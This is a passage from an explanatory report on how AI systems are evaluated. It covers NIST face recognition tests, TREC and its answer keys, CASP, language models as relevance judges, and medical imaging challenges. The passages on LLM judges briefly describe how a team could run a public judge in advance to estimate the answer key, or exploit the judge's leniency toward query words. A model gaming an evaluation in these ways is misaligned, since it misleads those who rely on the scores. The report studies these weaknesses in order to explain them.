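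In the search tests, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier to police forces and border agencies, announced in August that it had come first in every mugshot category, including the gallery of 12 million. It also came first in matching border pictures to visa portraits, with over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. In the verification tests, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* named QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate entrants early in the year.

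### The demographic report of 2019

On 19 December 2019 NIST published a study of whether face recognition errors were more common for some groups of people than for others. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.3 million images of 8.5 million people. The images came from mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and border pictures, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?* These records did not always state a person's race, so NIST sometimes used country of birth as a proxy.

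False matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among eastern Europeans. The rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten or more. Women had more false matches than men, though that gap was smaller. A threshold that looked safe on average would therefore leave travellers from the groups with more false matches at higher risk of being mistaken for somebody else.

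An industry association responded that only the poorest algorithms showed significant differences and that nobody would buy those anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*. That is hard to reconcile with NIST's summary, which reports a wide range of accuracy across groups in most of the algorithms it evaluated. The association's point that products vary was stronger. A buyer who chooses carefully can avoid much of the problem, but needs something like NIST's report to do so.

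The episode is good evidence of NIST's independence. NIST named the companies and published a result that campaigners immediately used against the technology, even though the agencies that supplied its images used the technology themselves. NIST also kept measuring bias. Biometric Update later reported that bias had decreased in newer NIST results as developers worked on it, while NIST was asking for comments on how best to measure it. By 2026 IDEMIA was advertising a "top tier" position for fairness in false positives. Developers may also have improved for other reasons, such as larger training sets, but a published score for each group gave them something to compete on.

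### The entry and the product

Under the 2021 agreement, a company can enter software that is not in use or commercially available. Grother and colleagues describe the algorithms as prototypes from mostly commercial laboratories. A buyer therefore has to ask the vendor which version it will receive and whether NIST tested that version.

Two versions of a vendor's software can differ greatly in accuracy even when neither was built to game the test. One entry from the Japanese company NEC prepared a face for comparison much faster than another NEC entry but missed people 20 times as often. A vendor could advertise the accuracy of its slow version and deliver the fast one. To guard against this, NIST publishes speed and memory use alongside accuracy and rejects entries that run too slowly, which at least rules out software that no customer could afford to run.

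NIST also tells the software what type of photograph it is about to receive, so that the software can adjust its processing. This is reasonable for a border agency that knows all its pictures come from the same kind of camera. But it overstates how well a product will perform if it has to process unlabelled images.

### Laboratory images and police cameras

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that governments use NIST's scores to justify using face recognition in conditions NIST did not test, and give London's Metropolitan Police as one example. They argue that the test images are too clean, the galleries too small and the people in benchmark datasets unlike those police film. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after software misidentified him from a poor surveillance image. An independent review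 of live trials in London could confirm only 8 of 42 matches.

The London figure is consistent with NIST's scores. It measures the share of alarms that were right, and as with the border agency above, that share can be low when very few of the people who pass the camera are on the list. This is why the public can learn little from a score of 99.95% about how often the police will stop the wrong person. The complaint about gallery size matters for companies that search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, but much less for a short watchlist.

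The most serious complaint is that NIST's test images are too clean. Canmetin and colleagues mention only webcam pictures among NIST's harder material. NIST also uses pictures from border lanes and kiosks, but none of the three kinds resembles pictures from a street camera at night. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* reports a similar criticism from Oosto, which sells video surveillance software, that even NIST's "wild" photographs are fairly clear and well lit, with the camera at face level. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions* describes a private test by the research company IPVM, in which some systems struggled with a list of about 2,500 faces when real cameras supplied the pictures.

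Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, says no single percentage can express a system's accuracy, according to GCN (2018). In its 2021 report, NIST warns that the lowest error rates come from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and rejects the idea that face recognition is a solved problem. NIST has tested video separately. In results published in 2017, even the more accurate algorithms identified people between about 60% and more than 99% of the time, depending on the footage, according to Identity Week's *NIST report underlines realities in facial video analysis*. For *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST planned to use footage taken from more than 300 metres away, from high platforms and of several people at once.

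NIST has been open about the limits of its test. But a police force can still quote the mugshot score and leave out the video score, and NIST cannot stop this because it is not a regulator.

### Companies that stay away

Amazon and IBM both sold face recognition to American police, but neither had entered NIST's tests by 2019. Amazon said its system could not be separated from its cloud platform, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*. IBM was reportedly still deciding. The campaign site Privacy SOS replied that 99 other developers, including Microsoft, had managed to package their software for NIST. It suspected that Amazon feared for its reputation.

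Amazon's explanation has some merit, since NIST accepts only software that runs without contacting a server, but Microsoft sells cloud services too. Without NIST results for Amazon, buyers had only the company's own figures. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* describes an internal test on 12,000 images in which Amazon found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how accurately its software classified gender. Nobody outside Amazon could check that result or compare it with a competitor's.

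NIST adds to this participation bias by publishing a result for everything it receives. It also admits developers to the search test only if they have first done well in verification, and in 2026 it was turning this condition into an explicit accuracy threshold. This screening saves computing, but it means that the average entrant in the search test is better than the average product on the market.

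A few products fall outside the test for technical reasons. NIST works with flat images, so it cannot assess Apple's Face ID or other systems that measure the face in three dimensions. (It did test three-dimensional scans in 2006.)

### Rankings as advertising

A high ranking in NIST's tests is commercially valuable. Paravision's *Key Considerations for Choosing a Face Recognition Partner* (2022), a guide from an American vendor, describes top results at NIST as a frequent requirement in public and private tenders. An NEC executive said in 2019 that federal agencies don't buy without checking with NIST, but the article quoting him found that few of the leaders in the test supplied the US government.

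With hundreds of entrants and many categories, almost any company can find a ranking to advertise. ROC (2025) called itself the top American vendor and, in searches, the "#2 Western Provider", which leaves out the Asian companies ahead of it. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that Entrust had climbed from 289th place to 178th. Near the top, differences in rank mean very little. On mugshots, Neurotechnology's miss rate is 0.22% and the leader's is 0.20%, a difference of one person in 5,000.

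NIST has relaxed its rules on how participants can advertise their involvement. The 2012 agreement prohibited them from using NIST's name in advertising for any related product. The 2021 agreement lets them use results for their own purposes if they include a link to the test and a fixed sentence saying that the results are not an endorsement. IDEMIA's August 2026 announcement omits that sentence and describes the company as "recognized" by NIST as a top-ranking participant. If the 2021 terms still apply, NIST does not seem to enforce them strictly.

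### Leaks, gaming and capacity

Nobody seems to have reported a leak of NIST's test images or a proven case of gaming. This is some evidence that neither has happened, since many competitors have had years and a motive to complain, but gradual tuning would leave no trace visible to outsiders. However, Neurotechnology's current verification entry is numbered only 21, which suggests far fewer submissions than the hundreds needed for the attacks described earlier.

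A likelier weakness is that copies of the test images exist outside NIST. Many American police forces publish mugshots, so some of the test faces may be on the web, where developers collect training data. A vendor that runs a government's face search could also come across the same visa or border pictures in its customer's system. NIST notes that a developer may receive customers' images when its product runs in the developer's own cloud. Sequestering the test images stops developers from taking them from NIST, but it doesn't show whether developers already have them.

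The secret image sets have also contained mistakes. In March 2020 NIST removed images that didn't belong in its mugshot tests, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the person. Miss rates then fell for every algorithm. NIST found and disclosed the error itself. The error probably distorted the scores more than the rankings.

Limited computing power has constrained NIST's tests for years. In 2020 NIST suspended searches through a gallery with several photographs per person because they took too much computing power. In August 2025 it halted FRTE, FATE and its iris recognition test together, planning to reopen on 8 September with new computers and new test images, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. The pause was short and affected all competitors alike, but it showed that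 the three programmes had no spare system to run on during the upgrade. NIST's fingerprint search test had a much longer gap. It relaunched 13 years after the previous one, as a vendor complained in Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*.

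## Shared tasks in speech, text search and protein structure

Developers must submit working software to enter NIST's face recognition tests. In a shared task, teams submit only their systems' outputs, so even a student with half-finished code can enter. A sponsor defines a problem and releases training data, and later releases test data without the answers. Each team runs its system on its own computers, returns the outputs by a deadline and gets a score computed in the same way as everyone else's. According to NIST's *TREC Lingo*, teams usually work on the training data for a couple of months, and the test data come out shortly before submissions are due.

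### The common task method

The method comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which has organised most of its speech and language research this way since 1987. In an abstract published by the American science association AAAS (2011), the linguist Mark Liberman recalls that the method began as an attempt to guard against fraud. A team can make a speech recogniser look impressive by choosing the speaker and sentences for a demonstration, and a sponsor has trouble telling such a system from a good one. If all teams transcribe the same unseen recordings, the sponsor can count the errors.

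Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that DARPA wanted more rigour and got it by giving its projects shared objectives, data and evaluation methods. Liberman has called this arrangement the Common Task Framework. It needs public training data, a group of competitors and a referee who scores them on data they cannot see. The statistician David Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, adopts Liberman's name and calls the framework the crucial and underappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling.

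Liberman thinks the main benefits were ones the sponsor had not been looking for. Newcomers could join a field without first collecting their own data, and researchers could compare methods quickly because everyone had worked on the same problem.

### How TREC makes its answer key

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run every year since 1992, applies the method to document search. Before it started, the largest collection in common use for testing search methods held about 12,000 documents. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a pioneer of statistical search, tried to interest the database company DIALOG in his techniques, but DIALOG held back because nobody had evaluated them on large collections.

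DARPA then paid Donna Harman of NIST to build a large test collection, and Harman persuaded the agency to let everyone use it. In Language Log's *TREC* (2025), Liberman, who helped gather the texts, remembers truckloads of magnetic tapes in incompatible formats. The first TREC used about 750,000 documents.

A TREC test starts with topics, which are written statements of what somebody wants to know. Assessors hired by NIST, most of them retired intelligence analysts, write many of the topics. Teams get the documents around March and the topics in May or June. By August they send back runs, each listing the documents a system found for every topic, best first. The assessors read documents and decide which are relevant only after the runs are in.

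So no answer key exists at the deadline for anyone to steal. But the teams have the questions and could read them and adjust their searches by hand. TREC allows this but classes any run that involved human help as manual, so that readers don't compare it directly with an automatic one.

The assessors cannot read every document for every topic. With 750,000 documents, even 50 topics would require 37.5 million decisions. TREC therefore uses pooling. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed this method in Britain in 1975 but could not find the money to try it. Soboroff and Awad (2026) describe the steps in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*. Each team ranks its runs in the order it wants NIST to judge them. NIST takes the same number of runs from each team, collects the top documents from each run (the top 100, in the original proposal) and merges them into one pool per topic.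 The assessor judges the documents in the pool, and all others count as irrelevant.

That last rule hurts systems that did not contribute to the pool. Suppose the pool for one topic consists of the top three documents from each of three systems, A, B and C. These overlap, so the pool contains only documents 1 to 5, and the assessor finds 1, 2 and 4 relevant. A year later somebody tests a new system, D, with the same key. D returns documents 1, 6 and 7. Document 6 is relevant, but no assessor has read it.

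| System | Top three documents | Precision, official key | Precision with D in the pool | Recall, official key | Recall with D in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| C | 1, 5, 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| D | 1, 6, 7 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/4 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system returned. Under the official key, D comes last on both. If D had been in the pool, it would have tied with A and C. The missing document also makes the other three systems' recall look higher than it is.

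How much this matters depends on how varied the pool is. Justin Zobel measured the effect in 1998 by rescoring each pooled run after deleting from the key the relevant documents that only that run had found. In the 1996 collection, including those documents had raised the runs' scores by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. In the 1994 collection, the average was 2.2%. These differences were small enough to justify reusing the collections for years. But Zobel removed one run at a time and left in whatever similar runs had contributed, so a wholly new kind of system could lose more.

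Pools also cover a smaller share of the documents as collections grow. In 2005, TREC found that documents of one popular type had crowded others out of its shallow pools, which made the test unfair to systems that retrieved other types. Soboroff and Awad say newer methods of choosing which documents to judge save work but can bias the collection further towards the systems that took part.

NIST releases the TREC judgments to participants in the autumn and to everyone else the following February, whereas it keeps its face images sealed. Each set of judgments serves as hidden data once and then becomes public training and test material, much as Wohnig and colleagues propose for language-model benchmarks.

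### What TREC was worth

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the return on TREC. Rowe and colleagues first considered asking researchers how much time and material TREC had saved them, but interviewees could not say what they would have done without it, and some thought whole companies might not have existed. The team then used contingent valuation, a technique from environmental economics in which people put a price on something nobody sells, such as clean air.

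Each respondent played a "bidding game". The survey computed a sum, Y, and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much to the research of the respondent's organisation:

Y = (M + N · R · V · P) · X

M is the membership fee of a data consortium, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. N is the number of people developing search systems at the organisation, and R is the share of them the respondent could speak for. V is the yearly cost of one of these people, about $146,000, and X is the number of years they had used TREC. P began at 50%. If a company had ten such people and five years of use, and the respondent could spek for all ten, the first question was whether TREC had been worth at least $4.7 million. A yes raised P to 70% and the amount to $6.1 million, a no lowered them to 25% and $2.8 million, and the questions continued until the answer changed.

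Rowe and colleagues concluded that each dollar spent on TREC between 1991 and 2009 returned $3.35 to researchers, counting only the organisations that responded, or $5.07 when extrapolated to the rest of the field in the United States. Running TREC cost about $29 million over that period, in 2009 dollars.

These figures are uncertain. An opening bid tied to half the research payroll encourages large answers, and RTI concedes that the starting point can affect the result. RTI recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and of the field's main professional society. Of the 404 who replied, 93 worked in the United States, and almost all of those had used TREC's collections. NIST was also paying for a study of its own programme. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any benefit to people who use search engines, which could easily be larger than all the benefits it includes.

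The report's individual cases are more persuasive than its ratio. Eric Brewer based the Inktomi search engine on a formula that William Cooper of Berkeley had published at TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search. He added that TREC had influenced web search companies less since the early 2000s, when its collections stopped keeping up with theirs in size.

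### Language models as relevance judges

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) reports that judging a typical track, TREC's term for a task, takes six contractors two to four weeks. Many tracks now test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer that cites them. The assessor lists the points a good answer should contain, then checks each sentence for those points and for support in the cited document. These judgments are harder to reuse than judgments of ranked documents. A new system's ranked list will mostly contain documents that assessors have already judged, but nobody will have judged the sentences in a newly written answer.

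Language models could do this work at a small fraction of the cost. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's assessors with UMBRELA, an open-source program that uses a language model to grade each passage. The two sets of grades produced very similar rankings of 77 runs from 19 teams in the 2024 RAG track. The paper concludes that the automatic grades can replace manual ones for measuring how well a run performs.

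Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz responded a month later, in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), that this claim does not withstand scrutiny. They worried that the reputation of the researchers who made it would bring it into general use before anyone had checked it.

Soboroff, who runs TREC but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the most basic argument against having language models write the answer key. Deciding whether a document answers a question is what a search engine does, so a model that does it well should be the search engine. If the model also writes the key, it puts a ceiling on measured performance, because a better system that ranks a relevant document first will lose points whenever the model has wrongly marked that document irrelevant. Human keys set a ceiling too, but for most of the field's history human performance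 was the goal.

The replacement would also end the test's secrecy. Teams cannot obtain TREC's answers before the deadline because assessors have not yet produced them. If the judge is a public program, any team can run it on the topics in June, estimate the answer key, and arrange its results to match. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which opened the dispute, considers the counterargument that a good judge would need too much computation to serve as a search engine. That counterargument fails when a team uses the judge only to reorder a few documents already found by a system that needs less computation. Teams may legitimately build judges into their entries, and some do. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes a system that combines several judges.

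Both sides rely on Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports values of about 0.8 for automatic checks on whether citations support an answer, and between 0.727 and 0.901 for automatic scoring of answer content. Even a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten is in the wrong order, which for 77 runs would be about 290 of 2,926 pairs.

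An automatic key can agree with the assessors about mid-ranked systems and still misrank the best ones. In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced TREC's relevance judgments with documents drawn at random from the pool, and the best systems appeared to be among the worst. A later analysis found that in one year's data, a relevant document had turned up in 11 runs on average and an irrelevant one in 3, so random picks favoured documents that many systems had found. The best systems scored poorly because they found documents that the others missed.

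Models also judge relevance more leniently than people do. Over three years of another TREC track, human assessors marked over 13% more documents irrelevant than UMBRELA did, according to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025). Leniency would do little harm to a ranking if it affected all systems equally. However, Soboroff cites a study in which models tended to wrongly accept passages containing words from the query, and a developer could exploit that by favouring such passages.

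By 2025 the debate had shifted from whether to use language models for assessment to how to use them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) observes that universities and companies have already adopted them and argues that they should help assessors judge more in the same time, not replace them. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes work towards a system in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest.

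TREC began to test automatic judges in 2026. Its new AutoJudge track, which Clarke and Dietz help to coordinate, collects fresh runs and has candidate judges label them before the official judgments exist. The judges are therefore tested on hidden data and cannot succeed by having memorised an old answer key. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) still classes automatic assessment as a research topic and adds that agreement with past TREC rankings is not enough to validate a new method. It also requires every proposal to include a plan for judging without NIST's resources, because the agency cannot predict them so far ahead. Organisers without money for assessors will be strongly tempted to use a language model instead.

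### CASP and answers that are not yet public

The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, has the strongest form of hidden data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the chain's sequence cheaply, but finding the shape takes laboratory work that used to last months or years. CASP asks laboratories for structures that they have solved but not yet published, or will soon solve. It gives the sequences to participants, who send back predicted shapes by a deadline. Assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

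The test relies on time-based secrecy. Its answers have not been published anywhere, so a developer cannot have trained on them, however much of the web it has copied. The host has to guard them only until the deadline, rather than for years. The host also uses each target only once, so nobody can tune a system to it through repeated scores.

The main score, according to University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions*, is the Global Distance Test. It lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts how many of the alpha-carbons (one central atom in each amino acid) lie within a given distance of their true position. The total score averages four such percentages:

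GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, and the others use 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 60% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8 scores 82. The wide limits give credit for getting the overall fold right, while the narrow ones reward precision.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered its AlphaFold system in 2018. AlphaFold got the overall shape right to a high standard for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, which had no known structure to use as a template. The next best team did so for 14. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median GDT-TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87 in the hardest group. Scientists informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. The change was so abrupt that in fiscal year 2024 the abstract in NIH's *Center for Critical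 Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the record of the US grant that supported the contest, still described models as "seldom competitive with experiment".

If DeepMind had published the same figures from its own test, biologists would have had good reason to wonder whether the answers had been in the training data. CASP could rule that out, and it had a quarter of a century of earlier results for comparison. A milder form of contamination remained possible. Proteins that share an ancestor often have similar shapes, so a relative's published structure can reveal part of the answer. CASP therefore scores targets without such a template separately.

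After predicting the structures of single proteins was largely solved, the organisers moved on to harder problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych and Moult, 2025) describes the 2024 round, which covered complexes of several molecules, proteins bound to small molecules such as drugs, RNA, and ensembles, the sets of different shapes that one molecule can take. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* announces a major expansion of the ensemble tests for 2026, along with varied RNA and DNA targets unlike known structures.

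According to the same announcement, laboratories can now solve some RNA and DNA structures so fast that CASP plans to shorten the time allowed for predicting them. This is a weakness of time-based secrecy, because the answers stay hidden only until the experiment is finished and published, and better instruments shorten that period. CASP also has to trust the laboratories that know the answers. It depends on the same laboratories for targets, so it cannot order large numbers of the kind it most wants to test.

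### Participants who help to set the tasks

In both programmes, the people being tested help to set the test. At TREC, any researcher may propose a track, a programme committee picks among the proposals, and volunteers run the ones it accepts. The organisers named in NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) come mostly from universities, but the RAG track also has one from Microsoft and one from the data company Snowflake. Five of that track's seven coordinators work at the University of Waterloo, which took part in TREC in 2025, though not necessarily in that track. Teams in the 2025 RAG track searched passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection, and the product search track used data from a contest that Amazon ran.

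A company could gain from this without changing any scores, by proposing a task that suits its product or supplying data its engineers have known for years. Several things limit the advantage. Where NIST can afford assessors, they judge the results. The agency publishes every run under the name of the team that submitted it. It also forbids participants to advertise with their results, something face recognition vendors do regularly. A company that steers a TREC track towards its strengths therefore gains little commercially.

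The expertise, however, is hard to replace. Soboroff and Awad point out that the first running of a track often defines the problem, and civil servants could hardly have done that alone for tasks ranging from genomics to spam. But relying on outside researchers reduces continuity. The committee usually has to end one track to make room for another, and it accepts a track only if enough researchers are interested. TREC therefore follows what researchers want to work on, which may not be what the public most needs measured.

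CASP separates the roles more clearly. The organisers choose the categories, laboratories outside the contest supply the answers, and independent assessors score predictions without seeing the teams' names. Participants can argue for new categories, and for RNA, CASP works with two other contests, RNA Puzzles and Kaggle. But the position of an atom is less open to dispute than the relevance of a newspaper article, so participants' influence over the choice of task is less likely to affect the scores.

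### Sponsors and survival

TREC has run every year since 1992. DARPA paid for the first collection, intelligence agencies have contributed since, and the National Science Foundation once funded the experts who judged a genomics track. The number of groups taking part was 22 in the first year, 121 in 2011, 46 in 2023 and 73 in 2025. Soboroff and Awad write that TREC faced an "uncertain and challenging calendar" in 2025, when the annual meeting took place online in December. NIST scheduled the 2026 meeting for 16 to 18 November and again invited participants to its campus. TREC 2026 had seven tracks, down from ten, even though it had taken back two sister programmes, for video and for language processing.

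CASP's funding was less secure because it depended on a research grant. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had supported it for years. The grant record lists $638,990 for fiscal year 2024, well under half of what TREC had cost in 2009, and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. NIH did not renew the grant in time. According to a July news report quoted in *CASP17?* (2025), a thread on the forum of the volunteer computing project Rosetta@home, emergency support from the University of California, Davis, would run out on 8 August. The university had told the two researchers who ran the programme that their jobs would end within weeks, and NIH officials had given the organisers no assurance about the programme's future.

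No scandal or dispute over results preceded this. Less than five years after publicly demonstrating AlphaFold's accuracy, the contest came within weeks of losing its whole staff over a sum that would pay for only a few engineers at an AI company. CASP did announce a 17th round for 2026, with more kinds of target than before, and again asked laboratories for structures they had not yet published.

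## Medical imaging challenges

Medical imaging contests, called challenges, have largely moved to the model-to-data arrangement that NIST uses for face recognition. Mammograms are part of patients' medical records, and few hospitals would post a hundred thousand of them online. CASP can send its questions to everyone because protein sequences aren't confidential.

### How a challenge runs

The organisers collect scans from one or more hospitals, remove the patients' names and ask experts to mark the right answer on each scan, such as the outline of a tumour. They publish some scans as training data and keep the rest hidden. Participants pack their program into a container, a file that holds everything the program needs to run. They upload it to a platform such as grand-challenge.org, which Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands operates. The platform runs the container on the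 hidden scans and posts the score.

*Towards the Automatic Segmentation, Modeling and Meshing of the Aortic Vessel Tree* (2025) describes a 2023 contest to segment the aorta, organised by Graz University of Technology and Essen University Hospital on grand-challenge.org. Teams could submit up to six containerised algorithms for testing on two hidden cases, then up to three for testing on five hidden cases. Results on those five cases determined which three teams reached the final, which used 150 artificially altered samples.

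*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 249 challenges from 2018 to 2023. Two-thirds took place at the yearly conference of MICCAI, a scientific society for medical image computing. The median challenge drew 12 teams, and the median task had 102 test cases. Until 2021, teams submitted only their results in more than 70% of each year's tasks, as they do in TREC, but by 2023 three-quarters of tasks required the program itself. Universities and hospitals run most challenges, often with public research money, and governments seldom run them.

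Recent contests strictly limit final submissions. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026) describes a 2025 breast MRI contest that allowed 15 practice submissions, at most one a day, and one final submission. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes a brain MRI contest from the same year that asked teams to adapt one general model to three tasks: recognising strokes, outlining a type of brain tumour and estimating brain age. Practice runs were unlimited, but each team had one final run per task and track. A single final run rules out adaptive overfitting to the final test set.

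Organisers sometimes compete in their own contests. *TriALS* (2026) describes a liver scan contest in which a separate team produced and held the test labels, and the organisers' teams had the same limits as everyone else.

### The mammography challenge

After breast cancer screening, American radiologists recall 9% to 10% of women for further tests, and only 4% to 5% of those recalled turn out to have cancer. In 2016 DREAM, which had already run dozens of biomedical contests, set out to learn whether AI could reduce these false alarms. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

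Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health-care provider, supplied 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women, of whom 952 had a cancer diagnosis within a year. To protect the women's privacy, participants could not download or view either the training or the test images. Teams therefore had to submit programs that trained behind a firewall, on computers that IBM and Amazon had donated. Half of the data was for training, 20% was for practice rounds in which each team could have up to nine submissions scored, and the remaining 30% was for the final. Teams could also train on their own images.

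The contest attracted 126 teams, and 31 reached the final. Their programs gave each examination a score for the likelihood of cancer within 12 months. The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen case with cancer above a randomly chosen case without it. It ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect program. The median team reached 0.611 and the best reached 0.855 in the version of the task that supplied only the latest images. Adding earlier mammograms and clinical information raised the best result only to 0.858.

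Radiologists give a yes or no rather than a score. To compare the programs with them, the organisers set each program's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers caught. They then compared specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared. The eight best teams also worked together on a weighted combination of their programs, and a further version added the radiologist's verdict.

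| Reader | Specificity, US data (sensitivity 85.9%) | Specificity, Swedish data (sensitivity 77.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Eight programs combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| One radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight programs and the radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% |

Among 10,000 American women, 110 of them with cancer, every reader in the table would find about 94 cancers. The radiologists would wrongly recall about 940 women, the best program about 3,330, and the combination of programs and radiologist about 790. Schaffter and colleagues estimate that the combination could spare more than half a million American women a year unnecessary tests. They call it theoretical for now, and they did not study how a program's opinion would influence radiologists.

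The Karolinska Institute in Sweden provided 166,578 examinations of 68,008 women, which the organisers used only to test programs that had already been trained. The 20 best programs finished in almost the same order as in the United States (correlation 0.98), and the best one's AUC rose to 0.903. Schaffter and colleagues think the Swedish cancers were easier to find because women there go longer between screenings.

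In Sweden, where two radiologists read each mammogram, the programs did not improve on the radiologists' joint assessment. Specificity was 98.1% with the programs and 98.5% without them. Much of AI's benefit to a single radiologist may therefore have come from having a second opinion of any kind.

The contest's results are now out of date. Its best single program in 2017 could not match one radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration later cleared MammoScreen, a product that grew out of the contest. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a 2024 review, includes a prospective Swedish study that Karin Dembrower and colleagues ran in 2021 and 2022, in which one radiologist working with a commercial program found no fewer cancers than two radiologists did.

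### Prostate scans in PI-CAI and after

PI-CAI, a contest to find prostate cancer on MRI scans, drew over 1,500 participants from 50 countries, according to UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025). Its dataset held 10,207 examinations from three Dutch centres and one Norwegian centre. According to *Z-SSMNet* (2022), the organisers released 1,500 of these to the public, kept 7,607 for their own use in training, and hid 100 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

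Teams first trained their programs on the public scans, and the organisers selected the five that scored best on the hidden test. They then retrained those five with the private scans added and tested them on the same 1,000 cases. Using the same test set to choose programs and to score them slightly inflates the scores of those chosen, as keeping the best of many variants does. The bias is probably small here because the organisers retrained the programs and averaged their outputs into a single system.

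*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024) compared that system with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 of the test cases. The system's AUC was 0.91, and *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* gives the radiologists' AUC as 0.86. It also reports that the system found 6.8% more significant cancers at the same specificity.

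The study also compared the system with the readings that the hospitals' own doctors made at the time, when they could consult colleagues and the patient's history. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that the study did not show the AI to be non-inferior to those readings. Non-inferior means no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.05. Whether headlines about AI beating radiologists were accurate therefore depended on which group of radiologists the AI was being compared with.

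A four-centre test could not show how the system would perform elsewhere. In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) planned a much larger follow-up, with 22,481 examinations from 46 cities in 22 countries. Instead of running another contest, the researchers retrained an updated version of the winning program, from the French company Guerbet, on 18,371 examinations. They then tested it on 2,010 examinations from 20 cities that had contributed no training data.

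The results came out in autumn 2026. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 on outside data. According to ICT&health's *AI spoort prostaatkanker op, prestaties verschillen per ziekenhuis* (2026), the AI was as accurate as an average radiologist, but its performance differed between hospitals. Most challenges could not have detected such differences, because the median task that Reinke and colleagues reviewed used data from a single centre.

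### When the answer key is uncertain

A prostate scan counts as positive in these tests if a pathologist has found significant cancer in a tissue sample. Men whose scans look normal usually have no biopsy, so nobody knows for certain that they are healthy. PI-CAI reduced this problem by following patients for at least three years. In its follow-up study, which included three groups of outside patients, between 33% and 67% of each group had no tissue result and were not followed over time.

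Saha and colleagues therefore used agreement rather than accuracy as their main measure. They asked whether the AI matched the diagnosis in the records at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. This is a sensible way to use incomplete records, but it limits how well the AI can score, because finding a real cancer that every doctor missed counts as an error. Using language models to judge search engines creates a similar limit.

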